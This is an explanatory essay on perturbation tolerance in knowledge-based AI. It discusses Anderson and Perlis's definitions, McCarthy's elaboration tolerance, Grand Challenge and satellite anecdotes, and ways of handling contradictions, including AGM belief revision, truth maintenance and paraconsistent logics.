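# Perturbation tolerance in knowledge-based AI: how systems can keep working when their knowledge, vocabulary, goals or sensors change

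## What is perturbation tolerance, and why would a reasoning system need it?

Perturbation tolerance is a system's ability to return quickly to its expected performance after a change in its surroundings or in the system itself. The term comes from the University of Maryland, where Michael Anderson, Donald Perlis and their colleagues used it in the 2000s for an ability they thought artificial reasoners badly lacked. They were thinking mainly of knowledge-based systems. Such a system has a knowledge base, a store of sentences in a formal language, which it treats as its beliefs and reasons from to decide what to do. It can fail outright when circumstances differ slightly from those its designers planned for, a tendency researchers call brittleness.

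### A delivery robot, changed one part at a time

Take a robot that carries parcels around an office building. Its knowledge base holds four facts and one rule:

- Office(Lee, 12)
- Office(Kim, 9)
- In(parcel1, mailroom)
- AddressedTo(parcel1, Lee)
- If AddressedTo(p, x) and Office(x, r), then Destination(p, r)

It also has the goal Delivered(parcel1), a range finder on the front that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a motor that drives the wheels. On an ordinary day, this is enough for the robot to infer Destination(parcel1, 12) from the facts and the rule, fetch the parcel and drive to room 12.

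Now Lee moves to room 14. A clerk adds Office(Lee, 14) and the constraint that nobody has two offices, but forgets to delete the old entry. The robot can now derive that Lee's office is not room 12, which directly contradicts the entry still in the knowledge base. The rule also gives two destinations for one parcel.

The goal's circumstances can change while the stored facts stay the same. The goal becomes impossible if Lee has left the company, and ambiguous if the company has hired a second Lee. The way a fact is written can also change while the goal stays the same. The clerk might type Ofice(Lee, 14), or the personnel department might adopt a database that puts the room first and exports Office(14, Lee). A program that compares symbols one by one finds no office for Lee in either entry, although a person reading them would.

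The hardware can change too. A knock can tilt the range finder so that every reading is twenty centimetres too long and the robot starts scraping door frames. A wheel can wear down and pull the robot to the left, or break and stop it. The passing of time is also a kind of change. If the mailroom closes at five and the robot is still comparing routes at ten past, it has spent too long on the comparison. A program that can't detect this will hang, meaning it will keep computing or waiting without making progress.

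### The definitions

In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis call all of these perturbations, which they define as any changes in the world or in the system that affect performance. Performance can be anything measurable about the system's operation, including the speed of reasoning, the validity of inferences, success at tasks and average reward over time. Perturbation tolerance is the ability to quickly re-establish the "desired/expected" level of performance, a wording that causes some trouble further on.

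They also define an anomaly as a deviation from expected values or outcomes. The tilted range finder is a perturbation, and the scrape against a door frame that the robot expected to clear is an anomaly. A system rarely has direct access to the perturbation, but it can detect one by comparing events with its expectations, which are recorded predictions about what an action will bring about or how well the system itself will perform. Without expectations, it has no anomalies from which to detect a perturbation.

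Anderson and Perlis also considered an unusually wide range of repairs. A system might make an easy repair, such as recalibrating a sensor, or a harder one, such as retraining a behaviour, changing its rules of inference, learning a new word, or switching between ontologies (the categories and relations it uses to describe a domain). They even include fixing misspellings and missing parentheses, which most designers would leave to whoever prepares the data.

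A designer could instead list the likely problems and write a remedy for each. For the delivery robot, a spelling checker, a rule that newer entries override older ones, and a weekly calibration routine would handle many of these. Anderson and Perlis concede that designers can often anticipate problems, but they doubt that this is the best long-run strategy, because the system then depends on circumstances never straying from what its designer foresaw. In 2005 they called brittleness arguably the single most important problem in AI. Perlis and Cox (2012) made much the same judgement in *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition*, a final report to their Air Force sponsors. All of them were working on the problem, and other researchers would have ranked it differently.

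### The older idea: elaboration tolerance

The Maryland group presented perturbation tolerance as a broader version of elaboration tolerance, a term John McCarthy had already introduced. McCarthy was a founder of artificial intelligence and the leading advocate of using formal logic for it. His draft *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 1988) described a first attempt to treat the concept systematically. The main paper followed at a conference in January 1998, and he kept revising it. A later version, *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003), called a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that a set of facts written in it is convenient to modify when new phenomena turn up or circumstances change.

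He worked the idea out on a children's puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. Saul Amarel had shown that three digits are enough to describe any situation in the puzzle. They give the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 32 combinations, some of them forbidden, and a student's search program finds a solution that takes eleven crossings.

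McCarthy's interest was in what happens when somebody alters the story. He listed about twenty variants, among them these:

- There are four missionaries and four cannibals. The puzzle now has no solution.
- There is one oar on each bank, and two people in the boat need two oars. A cannibal can cross alone to fetch the second oar, after which the original puzzle is back.
- The biggest cannibal cannot share the boat.
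- Three missionaries alone with one cannibal can convert him.
- There is a bridge.
- One of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk beside the boat.

People handle each of these changes easily. After hearing one extra sentence, they agree on what the new puzzle is and can judge whether a proposed solution works. Solving the new puzzle can be harder. McCarthy at first wrote that four missionaries and four cannibals could cross in a boat that holds three, but that five of each could not, until Joohyung Lee showed him that five could. Amarel's three-digit representation can accommodate almost none of these changes. It has no digit for an oar, and a digit that runs from 0 to 3 cannot represent a fourth missionary, so someone has to build a new representation.

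More expressive logics do better, but not as well as one would hope. One of McCarthy's own formalizations contains a sentence which implies that a group can cross only if it has more than zero and fewer than three members. To accommodate Jesus, a programmer can rewrite the sentence to leave him out of the count. The result is correct, but the programmer had to know the sentence's exact form and edit it, which McCarthy dismissed as "education by brain surgery". He wanted additive elaborations, in which one adds new sentences without changing the old ones. That often fails because the old sentences stay in force. If a programmer tries to enlarge the boat by adding a sentence that a group must have fewer than four members, the group must still have fewer than three, so the boat is no bigger. Adding that there are four missionaries to a statement that there are three produces a contradiction.

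Additive elaboration therefore needs nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. The reasoner concludes that the boat is ready to use if nobody has mentioned oars, but once somebody does, that conclusion holds only if there are oars in the boat. McCarthy acknowledged that he had no formalism as tolerant as English backed by ordinary background knowledge.

Other logicians tried to make the notion exact. *Beyond Minimizing Change*, a comparison of logical treatments of action, equates an approach's elaboration tolerance with the changes one can make to its conclusions by conjoining new information. It reports that, by this standard, almost all the approaches allow one to add new effects of an action and to drop preconditions. Amir (2001), in *Toward a Formalization of Elaboration Tolerance: Adding and Deleting Axioms*, also covered deletion. Anderson (2004),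 in *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents*, reports that Amir defines an elaboration as an action that someone takes to change a formal system.

That definition shows why the Maryland group wanted something broader. An agent may include more than a formal reasoner, and Anderson pointed out that coping with a changing world may mean altering its other components instead. A new axiom can't straighten a bent range finder, for example, though one about how to interpret its readings might help. Anderson's group had begun to build systems in which a layer of symbolic reasoning sat on top of adaptive controllers and could retrain them when necessary.

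The two notions also differ in who has to notice the change, which the phrase "extension and generalization" in the Maryland papers somewhat obscures. In McCarthy's examples, somebody knows what has changed and tells the program, and the only question is how much work that takes. Nobody tells the delivery robot that its wheel has worn down. Even if its knowledge base were elaboration tolerant enough to absorb any sentence a person added, the robot could keep driving into a door frame because nobody had added one about the wheel. Conversely, a controller that contains no sentences might recover from the worn wheel by adjusting a few numbers. Anderson and Perlis's term therefore requires the system to notice changes, and it also covers more kinds of component than McCarthy's.

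### A fence and a satellite

The group relies largely on two stories to argue that systems fall short in noticing problems. Both appear in the 2005 paper and, in more detail, in *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006).

The fence story comes from the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. One vehicle ran into a fence that its sensors could not sense. Because it had detected no obstacle, it kept trying to drive forward until somebody had to shut it down to stop its motors from burning out.

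Neither paper names the vehicle. The best match is Bob, the truck that the California Institute of Technology entered in the first race, in the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. Nagle (2004), in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem*, reproduces DARPA's summary, which says that the Caltech vehicle veered off at mile 1.3 of a 142-mile course, went through a fence, tried to return to the road and could not get through the fence again. DARPA then disabled it by remote command. Caltech gave the same distance and specified that the fence was barbed wire. Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge* reports that Bob took out part of a fence at a gate and was confused by the accident. None of these accounts mentions motors about to burn out. The closest match for that detail is another vehicle, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, which got stuck on a bank of gravel and spun its wheels until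 the rubber caught fire. Perhaps the Maryland authors combined the two incidents, or perhaps they had a fuller account of Bob's.

The point holds either way, and the race supplied other examples. An entry called SciAutonics I left the route at mile 0.75 and then stood still for ninety minutes while its sensors tried to find the way back, a clear case of hanging. Anderson and Perlis's remedy is an expectation of forward progress. If a vehicle predicts that its position will change when it commands its motor to drive, and checks that prediction, it can detect a problem without a fence detector. The check has to use the right measurement, because a counter of wheel turns on Sandstorm would have registered progress while the vehicle was stuck. Knowing that it is stuck is only a first step for a vehicle, but it is enough to stop the motor and try reverse.

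In the satellite story, mission control commanded a satellite to turn and look at a distant star. The turn pointed its communications dish away from Earth, so it could receive no further commands, and the ones it already had didn't include an instruction to turn back. According to the 2006 version, controllers lost the satellite after waiting months for its orbit to bring it into a position where it could receive commands.

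Neither paper names the satellite or gives a year or source, and a search finds only similar incidents. JPL's *Radio Contact with Voyager 1 Lost* announced that in December 1979 the spacecraft had turned for a course correction on its way to Saturn, breaking its link with Earth, and had apparently failed to turn back. Unlike the satellite in the story, Voyager 1 was designed to turn back automatically. NASA later explained that an optical sensor had locked on to Alpha Centauri instead of the star Canopus, and engineers restored contact by sending commands. In July 2023, planned commands accidentally left Voyager 2's antenna pointing two degrees away from Earth. This is closer to the story, but Data Center Dynamics' *NASA accidentally points Voyager 2 satellite in the wrong direction, loses connection* reported that the spacecraft resets its orientation several times a year, so it too had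 a built-in way to restore contact.

The Maryland researchers suggest that a satellite with a general expectation of frequent contact with Earth might have noticed the silence and responded. Engineers already build that expectation into some spacecraft. NASA's ICON satellite has a timer that switches its power off and on again after eight days without contact. In 2022 the timer reset the power, but according to SciTechDaily the team still could not pick up a signal. A careful engineer can thus supply the missing expectation in advance, though the system may still not recover. The researchers' satellite story, if true, shows that one team omitted a precaution. A single anecdote is not enough to show that such precautions will always prove inadequate eventually, or that systems need a general ability to monitor their own performance.

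### Small changes that stop everything

Anderson and colleagues accept, up to a point, that larger perturbations deserve more attention. A large change usually does more damage and is worth a deliberate response, while a drastic response to a tiny change can do more harm than leaving it alone.

They put perturbations that block any further progress on a task in a separate class, called barrier perturbations. The size of these is difficult to measure or irrelevant. An incorrect or missing fact can be a barrier, as can a direct contradiction that threatens every later inference. Their main example is a program that takes commands in English and encounters a word it does not know. If the word is central to the request, the program cannot carry out ninety per cent of the command and skip the rest. It has to learn the word or get the user to rephrase.

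A small perturbation can do more harm than a widespread one. Wear on a wheel affects every journey the delivery robot makes, but every parcel still arrives, a little late. Deleting one short sentence, Office(Lee, 12), means that Lee's parcel never leaves the mailroom. The deletion does no harm to Kim's parcels, and it would do little harm to Lee's if the robot could ask at reception. Whether a perturbation is a barrier therefore depends on the task and on what other means the system has of doing it. This is one reason to value a system that can ask for help, which Anderson and Perlis count as a useful response even when the system cannot work out what has gone wrong.

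### How well does the definition hold up?

Suppose the building's manager lays thick carpet in the corridors. Robot A has a powerful motor and keeps delivering twenty parcels an hour. Robot B slows to ten, detects the drop, increases the power to its wheels, and returns to twenty before lunch. Under Anderson and Perlis's definition, the carpet is a perturbation for B but not for A, because A's performance never changed. B has therefore demonstrated perturbation tolerance and A has not, even though a buyer would prefer A.

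Withstanding a change and recovering from one are different abilities, and the formal definition covers only recovery. The group also uses the term more loosely to cover both, as when Anderson describes it as the general ability to cope with a complex and changing environment. This does little harm unless someone compares systems by recovery time alone. A fair comparison would fix the list of changes in advance, regardless of which system they hurt, and count all the performance each system loses, so that a system gets credit for avoiding losses as well as for recovering from them.

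The broken wheel raises a harder problem. Suppose the robot can still drag itself along and deliver at most eight parcels an hour. If recovery means returning to the desired level of twenty, no robot can tolerate this perturbation. If it means returning to the expected level, the robot can recover by lowering its expectation to eight, which seems right, but it could also recover, and faster, by lowering its expectation to zero and stopping. The definition needs an outside standard, and the natural one is the best performance the damaged system could still achieve. Anderson and his colleagues lean this way when they discuss cases. They say that a system that moved itself into a safe state and called for help would in many cases be a significant improvement on existing ones, although a robot waiting for a mechanic has not re-established its performance. They also don't specify how soon recovery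 must happen to count as "quickly", which might be minutes for a parcel robot and weeks for a spacecraft beyond Jupiter.

Finally there are changes that make no difference yet. Kim moves out of room 9 and nobody updates the knowledge base. Office(Kim, 9) is now false, but as long as no parcel comes for Kim the robot never uses the sentence and its deliveries go on exactly as before. By the definition nothing has perturbed it. (This assumes that deliveries are the measure. Anyone who scored the robot on the proportion of its beliefs that are true would have to say otherwise, and a definition that admits any measurable aspect of a system's operation allows them to.)

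Anderson and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the world is too large to model in full and they see no reason to spend resources on changes that don't affect performance. For a robot with thousands of stored facts, that is hard to dispute. The policy also has drawbacks, which they partly acknowledge. If conditions improve in a region that a system has reason to avoid, the system will keep avoiding it and miss the benefit. They call this a failure of detection, although by their own definition there was no perturbation to detect. With Kim's office, the problem appears later, when the first parcel addressed to Kim arrives and the robot heads for room 9, where its stored facts still place Kim.

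## What should a system do when its knowledge base contradicts itself?

When the delivery robot reaches room 9 and reads somebody else's name on the door, it records that room 9 is not Kim's office. Its knowledge base still contains the old sentence, Office(Kim, 9). From this one contradiction, a program that reasons in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, can prove any statement, including ones unrelated to Kim's office.

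A smaller knowledge base makes this easier to follow. Suppose the robot has only four sentences:

- p: the door is open
- ¬p: the door is not open
- b: the battery is low
- b → r: if the battery is low, the robot should return to base

Perhaps one sensor reported an open door and another a shut one. Nothing is wrong with the two sentences about the battery. Now let q be any sentence whatever. Classical logic allows this derivation:

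1. p (in the knowledge base)
2. ¬p (in the knowledge base)
3. p ∨ q, meaning "p or q" (from line 1, because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is)
4. q (from lines 2 and 3, because p or q is true and p is not)

If q is ¬r, the robot has proved that it should not return to base. It can also prove r from the battery sentences, so it has proofs for and against every course of action. Logicians call this explosion, or *ex contradictione quodlibet* ("from a contradiction, anything"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century. No one in antiquity seems to have accepted its conclusion, and in the late fifteenth century the Cologne School rejected the step to line 4.

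How much explosion matters in practice depends on the program. Some theorem provers answer a question by assuming that the statement to be proved is false and looking for a contradiction. Such a prover can find the clash between p and ¬p immediately and answer yes to any question, unless its search has to start from the question. A program that only chains if-then rules never takes the step to line 3, so it doesn't explode, but it may still produce one plan that drives through the door and another that opens it first.

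A sensible robot would return to base, since its reasons for doing so have nothing to do with the door. One way to make this precise is to use the maximal consistent subsets of the knowledge base, which are the consistent subsets that would become inconsistent if any omitted sentence were added. There are two here, {p, b, b → r} and {¬p, b, b → r}. Both imply r, but only the first implies p and only the second implies ¬p. The robot therefore has good grounds for returning to base but none for taking a view on the door. It is reasonable to judge any method of handling the contradiction by whether it gives this result.

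### Why designers can't simply keep contradictions out

As a precaution, a system can test its knowledge base for consistency whenever a new sentence arrives. A truth table is enough for the door and the battery. The letters p, b and r have 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false, and none makes all four sentences true. But each extra letter doubles the number of rows, so a hundred letters give about 10³⁰. Good programs avoid most of this work on many practical problems, though no known method is fast on all of them.

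Checking consistency is harder in first-order logic, which adds variables and the words "every" and "some", because no program can do it for every knowledge base. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. For any program M, one can write a finite set of first-order sentences that describes M's steps, and then add the sentence "M never halts". If M halts, the description implies that it does, so the set is inconsistent. If M runs forever, the set is consistent, because M's endless run makes every sentence in it true. A general consistency checker could therefore tell whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

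A program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but otherwise it may search forever without establishing that the knowledge base is consistent. Direct contradictions are much easier to find, since the program only has to check whether the knowledge base already contains the negation of a new sentence. Perlis, in *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency* (1997), accepted that designers can establish consistency if they severely restrict the language and the methods of inference. He thought such restrictions unsuitable for an everyday agent, which cannot control what people tell it.

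Eleven years earlier, Perlis had argued in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* that an agent's own sensible guesses, and not only bad data, will make its beliefs inconsistent. He was writing about default reasoning, the kind of nonmonotonic reasoning that assumes McCarthy's boat is ready for use as long as nobody has mentioned oars. A default reasoner that is told Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly. Perlis split this inference into an oracle, which establishes that the reasoner doesn't know Tweety to be flightless, and a jump, which turns "tentatively, Tweety flies" into "Tweety flies". If the reasoner then learns that Tweety is an ostrich, it needs a fix, which suppresses the earlier conclusion and marks Tweety as atypical.

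A reasoner that has to correct its default conclusions has evidence that they are sometimes wrong. Perlis called a reasoner Socratic if it believes that at least one of its current default conclusions is false, and recollective if it can list the default conclusions it has drawn and tell which of them it still holds. He proved that no reasoner can be Socratic, recollective and consistent at the same time.

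The proof is short. Imagine a robot zookeeper with 1,000 birds on its books, all apparently healthy. By default it believes

Flies(bird1), Flies(bird2), …, Flies(bird1000).

Because it is recollective, it knows that these are its default conclusions. Because it is Socratic, it believes that at least one of them is false:

¬(Flies(bird1) ∧ Flies(bird2) ∧ … ∧ Flies(bird1000)),

where ∧ means "and". These 1,001 sentences can't all be true. Yet no two of them contradict each other, and removing any one makes the rest consistent, so a search for direct contradictions would find nothing. Each sentence is also reasonable. If every judgement about a bird had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 1,000 were right would be about one in 23,000.

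The explicit list is essential. Perlis showed that a reasoner's belief that some of its beliefs are false does not by itself produce a contradiction, contrary to what David Israel had suggested in 1980. To derive a contradiction, the reasoner would have to conjoin all its beliefs, which requires the further belief that it has them all. A written record of 1,000 birds avoids this difficulty.

J. T. Nutter had proposed that a reasoner should label its default conclusions as tentative and never assert them outright. "Tentatively, bird 1 flies" doesn't conflict with "some bird does not fly". Perlis's answer relies on his definition of a belief as a sentence that an agent is willing to use as a step in planning what to do. Someone who sets out for their parked car and makes no other arrangements believes it is still there, even if they admit that it might not be, while someone who also looks up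 the bus times believes only that it is probably there. The zookeeper keeps every cage shut, because each bird might fly away, and worries when the vet is late, because some bird must be ill. Its plans use all 1,001 sentences, so by Perlis's definition it believes them all, whether or not they are labelled tentative.

I think that is a good reply to Nutter, but a robot could also avoid the contradiction by storing probabilities. It could give each bird a 0.99 probability of being able to fly and give a probability close to 1 that at least one can't, and these figures are compatible. Perlis's theorem therefore applies to systems that turn guesses into plain sentences. Knowledge-based systems commonly do this because plain sentences are much easier to plan with.

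Keeping a system consistent can prevent it from drawing the conclusions it was built to draw. McCarthy's method of circumscription assumes as few exceptions as the facts allow, and normally lets a reasoner conclude that Tweety, a bird, flies. Perlis proved that adding the sentence "some bird does not fly" blocks that conclusion, because Tweety could be the bird in question. Raymond Reiter's default logic does a little better. A reasoner with a list of all the birds can conclude that one after another flies, but must then conclude that the last one can't.

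### Checking the rules before use

Designers can at least remove some contradictions before a system is put into use. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, compared five programs for checking rule bases, including their own, COVER. They defined four kinds of anomaly: redundant rules, circular rules, missing rules, and ambivalence, which concerns contradictions. The designer declares certain combinations of sentences impermissible, such as that a person is male and that the same person is pregnant. A sentence together with its negation is automatically impermissible. A knowledge base is ambivalent if its rules can lead from some permissible input to an impermissible combination.

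For example, one rule classes anybody enrolled in a graduate course as a graduate student, and another classes anybody enrolled in an undergraduate course as an undergraduate. The rules cause no trouble until a student, Marvin, enrols in one course of each kind. If the designer has declared that nobody can be both a graduate student and an undergraduate, the checker can report the possible conflict before anyone enrols in both.

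The simplest programs compare rules in pairs, which for 500 rules means 124,750 comparisons, and they still miss many contradictions. CHECK, which Lockheed developed in the mid-1980s, detected conflicts only between rules with identical conditions. It would have missed the conflict between "if P and Q, then R" and "if Q, then not R", which arises whenever P and Q are both true. Finding contradictions that emerge through chains of rules takes a fuller check, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the knowledge base. COVER's fastest tests might take a few minutes on a workstation of the time, while its fullest often took several hours. For unrestricted first-order logic, the undecidability result rules out a complete check.

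Heuristics can greatly reduce the number of combinations a program has to generate. The oldest of the five programs would have had to generate 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³, combinations to look for missing rules in a knowledge base with 49 inputs of three values each. COVER generated about 11,000, because it considered only inputs that existing rules connected and tried small combinations first. It could therefore overlook a missing rule that depended on inputs no existing rule connected.

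A checker could immediately report a contradiction if a designer had entered both p and ¬p into the robot's knowledge base. It can't help when the two sentences come from different sensors while the robot is working, because it tests only permissible inputs, and p and ¬p are not permissible together. Passing the check means that consistent inputs won't produce contradictory conclusions, but it doesn't specify what the robot should do when the inputs contradict each other.

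Even when programs check a knowledge base before it is used, they find symptoms, and a person has to find the cause. Preece and colleagues give the example of a rule "if L1 and L2, then M" beside the more general "if L1, then M". The longer rule looks redundant, but the author may have mistyped the condition in the shorter one. Deleting the longer rule would then hide the mistake.

### Deciding which belief to give up

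The theory of belief revision starts where the checkers stop, with new information that conflicts with what a running system already believes. Its dominant model is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the model in detail. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that already contains everything that follows from it. K * p stands for the result of revising K by a new sentence p, and six basic postulates restrict what that result may be:

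- Closure: K * p contains all its own logical consequences.
- Success: K * p contains p.
- Inclusion: K * p contains nothing beyond what follows from K and p together.
- Vacuity: if K doesn't contain ¬p, the agent simply adds p and draws the consequences.
- Consistency: K * p is consistent, provided that p is.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent inputs produce the same result.

The standard way to revise a set of beliefs K to include p is to remove ¬p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply ¬p, and then add p. In symbols, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where * is revision, ÷ removes a sentence, and + adds one with its consequences.

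Suppose a robot believes that the door is shut (¬p) and that the battery is low (b), and a sensor then reports that the door is open (p). The six postulates allow the robot to change its belief about the battery as well as the door, although one would expect only the belief about the door to change. Since the robot's belief set K contains everything that follows from ¬p, it contains ¬p ∨ ¬b, "the door is shut or the battery is not low". Together with b, that sentence implies ¬p, so to give up ¬p the robot must also give up either b or the disjunction. If it gives up b and keeps the disjunction, adding p makes it conclude that the battery is not low. This revision satisfies all six postulates, even though the sensor reported only on the door.

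Gärdenfors's remedy was epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how much the agent would lose in giving them up. He thought laws should usually rank above single facts because they explain more. The robot keeps b when it gives up ¬p if and only if ¬p ∨ b ranks strictly above ¬p. A designer who trusts the battery gauge independently of the door sensor can rank them that way. But someone has to supply the ranking, and its effects on sentences like ¬p ∨ b are hard to foresee.

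AGM has a more basic problem with the four-sentence knowledge base, which is already inconsistent. An AGM belief set contains all its logical consequences, and a contradiction implies every sentence in the language. All inconsistent belief sets are therefore identical, so the model cannot recover what the robot believed before.

Theorists avoid this by working with a belief base, a list of sentences without their consequences. An operation called consolidation then removes enough sentences to make the list consistent. In the robot's case, consolidation can keep only p, keep only ¬p, or drop both if nothing favours either. All three results contain b and b → r, so the robot returns to base. Dropping both matches the standard set by the maximal consistent subsets.

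Dropping every suspect is harmless here because there are only two, but in a longer chain of reasoning it could remove a dozen good rules along with one bad one. In *Analytic Modal Revision for Multi-agent Systems*, Di Giusto and Governatori write that when no ranking is available, the choice is between deleting all the suspects and choosing among them arbitrarily. They preferred to weaken the rules involved. Their agents also store sensor readings in a more cautious form, so that conflicting readings become "at least one sensor reads p" and "at least one sensor reads ¬p". These statements don't contradict each other, and they preserve the disagreement for anyone who wants to investigate it, but they don't tell the robot whether it can get through the door.

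Perlis's main objection to AGM was to its Success postulate, which requires the agent to accept whatever it heard last. He called this "recency-prejudice". Someone who reads in a newspaper about a wobble in the orbit of "the first planet, Mars" concludes that the reporter meant Mercury, and doesn't change their beliefs about the order of the planets. Perlis wanted the agent to weigh old and new beliefs on equal terms, during a period in which it has both and fully accepts neither.

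Belief revision can accommodate much of this. In semi-revision (1997), an agent adds the new sentence to its belief base and then consolidates the base, removing sentences until it is consistent. The new sentence may be among those removed. Makinson's screened revision, also from 1997, protects a core of beliefs from any input. Perlis complained that almost no work on belief change dealt with the period of contradiction. Semi-revision does include such a period, because the base contains both conflicting sentences until it is consolidated, but it doesn't specify what the agent should infer or investigate during that time.

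### Keeping the reasons for each belief

A ranking is easier to defend if the system remembers why it believes each sentence. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes a subsystem that records pieces of proofs as a problem solver produces them and uses the records to update its beliefs. Each conclusion has a justification, which lists the sentences that directly support it. The subsystem can follow these justifications back to the assumptions on which a conclusion depends.

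For the robot, the records might look like this:

| Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|
| p, the door is open | The morning log, assuming that nobody has shut the door since |
| ¬p, the door is not open | The camera, assuming that nothing covers its lens |
| b, the battery is low | The voltage reading |
| r, return to base | b and the rule b → r |
| Drive through the door | p |

When the robot finds p and ¬p together, it traces them back to the assumptions about the log and the lens. If it withdraws the assumption about the log, p loses its support, and so does the plan to drive through the door. The justification for r uses neither, so r stays and the robot doesn't have to prove it again. If somebody later finds a sticker over the lens, the robot can restore the assumption about the log, along with p and the plan.

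Doyle's system used the same records for dependency-directed backtracking. A simpler problem solver that reaches a contradiction undoes its most recent choice and tries again. If the robot's most recent choice was which lift to take, it could try every lift in the building without resolving the contradiction about the door. With recorded reasons, the robot can go straight to a choice that contributed to the contradiction.

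Johan de Kleer's 1986 variant stores each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The robot can then record that the log and the camera can't both be right, and keep track of what follows in either case. KB-Reducer, one of the programs in the survey by Preece and colleagues, adapted this approach to compute the sets of inputs that would produce each possible conclusion. This helped it find contradictions across whole chains of rules, but the computation required grows exponentially, as mentioned earlier.

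Truth maintenance requires the system to record every inference and keep the records up to date. The method also depends on what the system recorded. If p and ¬p had entered the knowledge base as bare facts, tracing them back would lead nowhere. Even a successful trace finds only the assumptions behind the contradiction, not which of them is false, so the robot still needs a ranking, a further observation or a guess. The ranking can be much smaller than the one AGM needs, because it has to compare only the assumptions behind this one contradiction. Perlis admired Doyle's work for allowing new beliefs to contradict old ones, and regretted that most later theorists had gone back to assuming consistency.

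### Reasoning with the contradiction still there

All these methods try to restore consistency. Paraconsistent logics instead let a system keep reasoning while the contradiction remains. A logic is paraconsistent if p and ¬p together don't imply every other sentence. One of the simplest is LP, which Graham Priest published in 1979. It has three truth values: true, false and both. A robot's designer can read "both" as "the robot has evidence both for and against the sentence", without believing that contradictions can be true.

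Negation swaps true and false and leaves "both" unchanged. The other connectives work as follows:

| A | B | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | both | both | true | both |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| both | true | both | true | true |
| both | both | both | both | both |
| both | false | false | both | both |
| false | true | false | true | true |
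| false | both | false | both | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

In LP, a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true or both in every case where all the premises are true or both. To see that LP doesn't explode, let p be both and q be false. Then ¬p is also both, and since q is false, it doesn't follow from p and ¬p. In the derivation at the start of this section, line 3 still follows, since p ∨ q is also both. Line 4 doesn't follow, and this is the same step that the Cologne School rejected.

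But the robot also needs that step to conclude that it should return to base. Suppose b is both and r is false. The table gives b → r the value both, so both battery sentences pass and r fails. LP therefore blocks the inference from "the battery is low" and "if the battery is low, return to base" to "return to base". This inference would fail even if the robot had no beliefs about the door, so LP is much too restrictive a response to an isolated contradiction. In LP, the robot can conclude at most that either it should return to base or the battery is both low and not low.

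Other paraconsistent logics recover r. Newton da Costa's systems keep the ordinary if-then inference and add a symbol for marking a sentence as consistent. A contradiction leads to explosion only if it involves a sentence marked this way. Diderik Batens's adaptive logics treat every sentence as consistent until a contradiction turns up. Since nothing suggests that the battery is both low and not low, the robot can discard that possibility and conclude r. It can't do the same with p, because it has already found p ∧ ¬p, so explosion remains blocked.

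Adaptive logics can also withdraw conclusions. Suppose a reasoner has ¬s and "s or t" and infers t. If it later derives s from other premises, it has found a contradiction involving s, and it withdraws t. This requires no new information, only further reasoning. A conclusion may therefore stay provisional for a long time, and in general there may be no procedure that can confirm it won't be withdrawn later.

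### Should a contradiction be a nuisance or a clue?

In his 1997 paper, Perlis doubted that paraconsistent logics were likely candidates for what he had begun to call perturbation tolerance, because they "tend not to note and attempt to resolve contradictions", though he allowed that they were one possible approach. He thought a contradiction was often the best available guide to what a reasoner should do next.

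His examples show why. Roberta, an imaginary robot, believes John is tall. Stan tells her John is short. They argue until they realise they know two different Johns. Belief revision would have Roberta reject one of two true sentences, and truth maintenance would at best lead her to look for a faulty assumption behind one of them. LP would let her hold both forever without asking what was wrong. The right repair is to give the two men different names, and the contradiction prompts her to look for it. In another example, Roberta has a lock's combination on a piece of paper, but the lock won't open. She tries the number again, then considers whether rain has blurred the ink, and experiments with similar numbers.

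*Paraconsistent Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers an answer to this complaint, though it doesn't address Perlis. Computer scientists have techniques for removing inconsistent information, but these have limited scope and can't guarantee a consistent result, since no general algorithm can identify every logical falsehood. A system that repairs each contradiction it finds therefore still needs protection from those it hasn't found, and a paraconsistent logic stops these from producing spurious answers. Da Costa's consistency symbol and Batens's withdrawn inferences also weaken the charge that these logics fail to note contradictions. The charge that they don't try to resolve contradictions stands, since neither system would send the robot to look at the door.

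The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Perlis's proposal needs an inference method that doesn't derive every sentence from a contradiction. He wanted Roberta to keep all her powers of reasoning while she sorted out a contradiction, but to avoid drawing further conclusions from the two disputed sentences. This requires paraconsistent behaviour, at least until the repair is complete. Perlis's *Consistency at the Core of Commonsense* (2011) describes the repair as a separate task, in which the agent treats its knowledge base as the puzzle and asks why both sentences are there. He and his colleagues developed active logic in an attempt to let a reasoner start that task in the middle of its other reasoning.

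Perlis also acknowledged that Roberta can judge between two sentences about John only because she has plenty of other beliefs that are not in dispute. If her knowledge base were full of contradictions on every subject, she would have nothing reliable to judge with. For a system with many contradictions hidden deep in its knowledge base, he advised against long chains of inference, because they might bring up more contradictions than the system could resolve.

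## How can a reasoner notice trouble while it is still reasoning, so that it does not hang?

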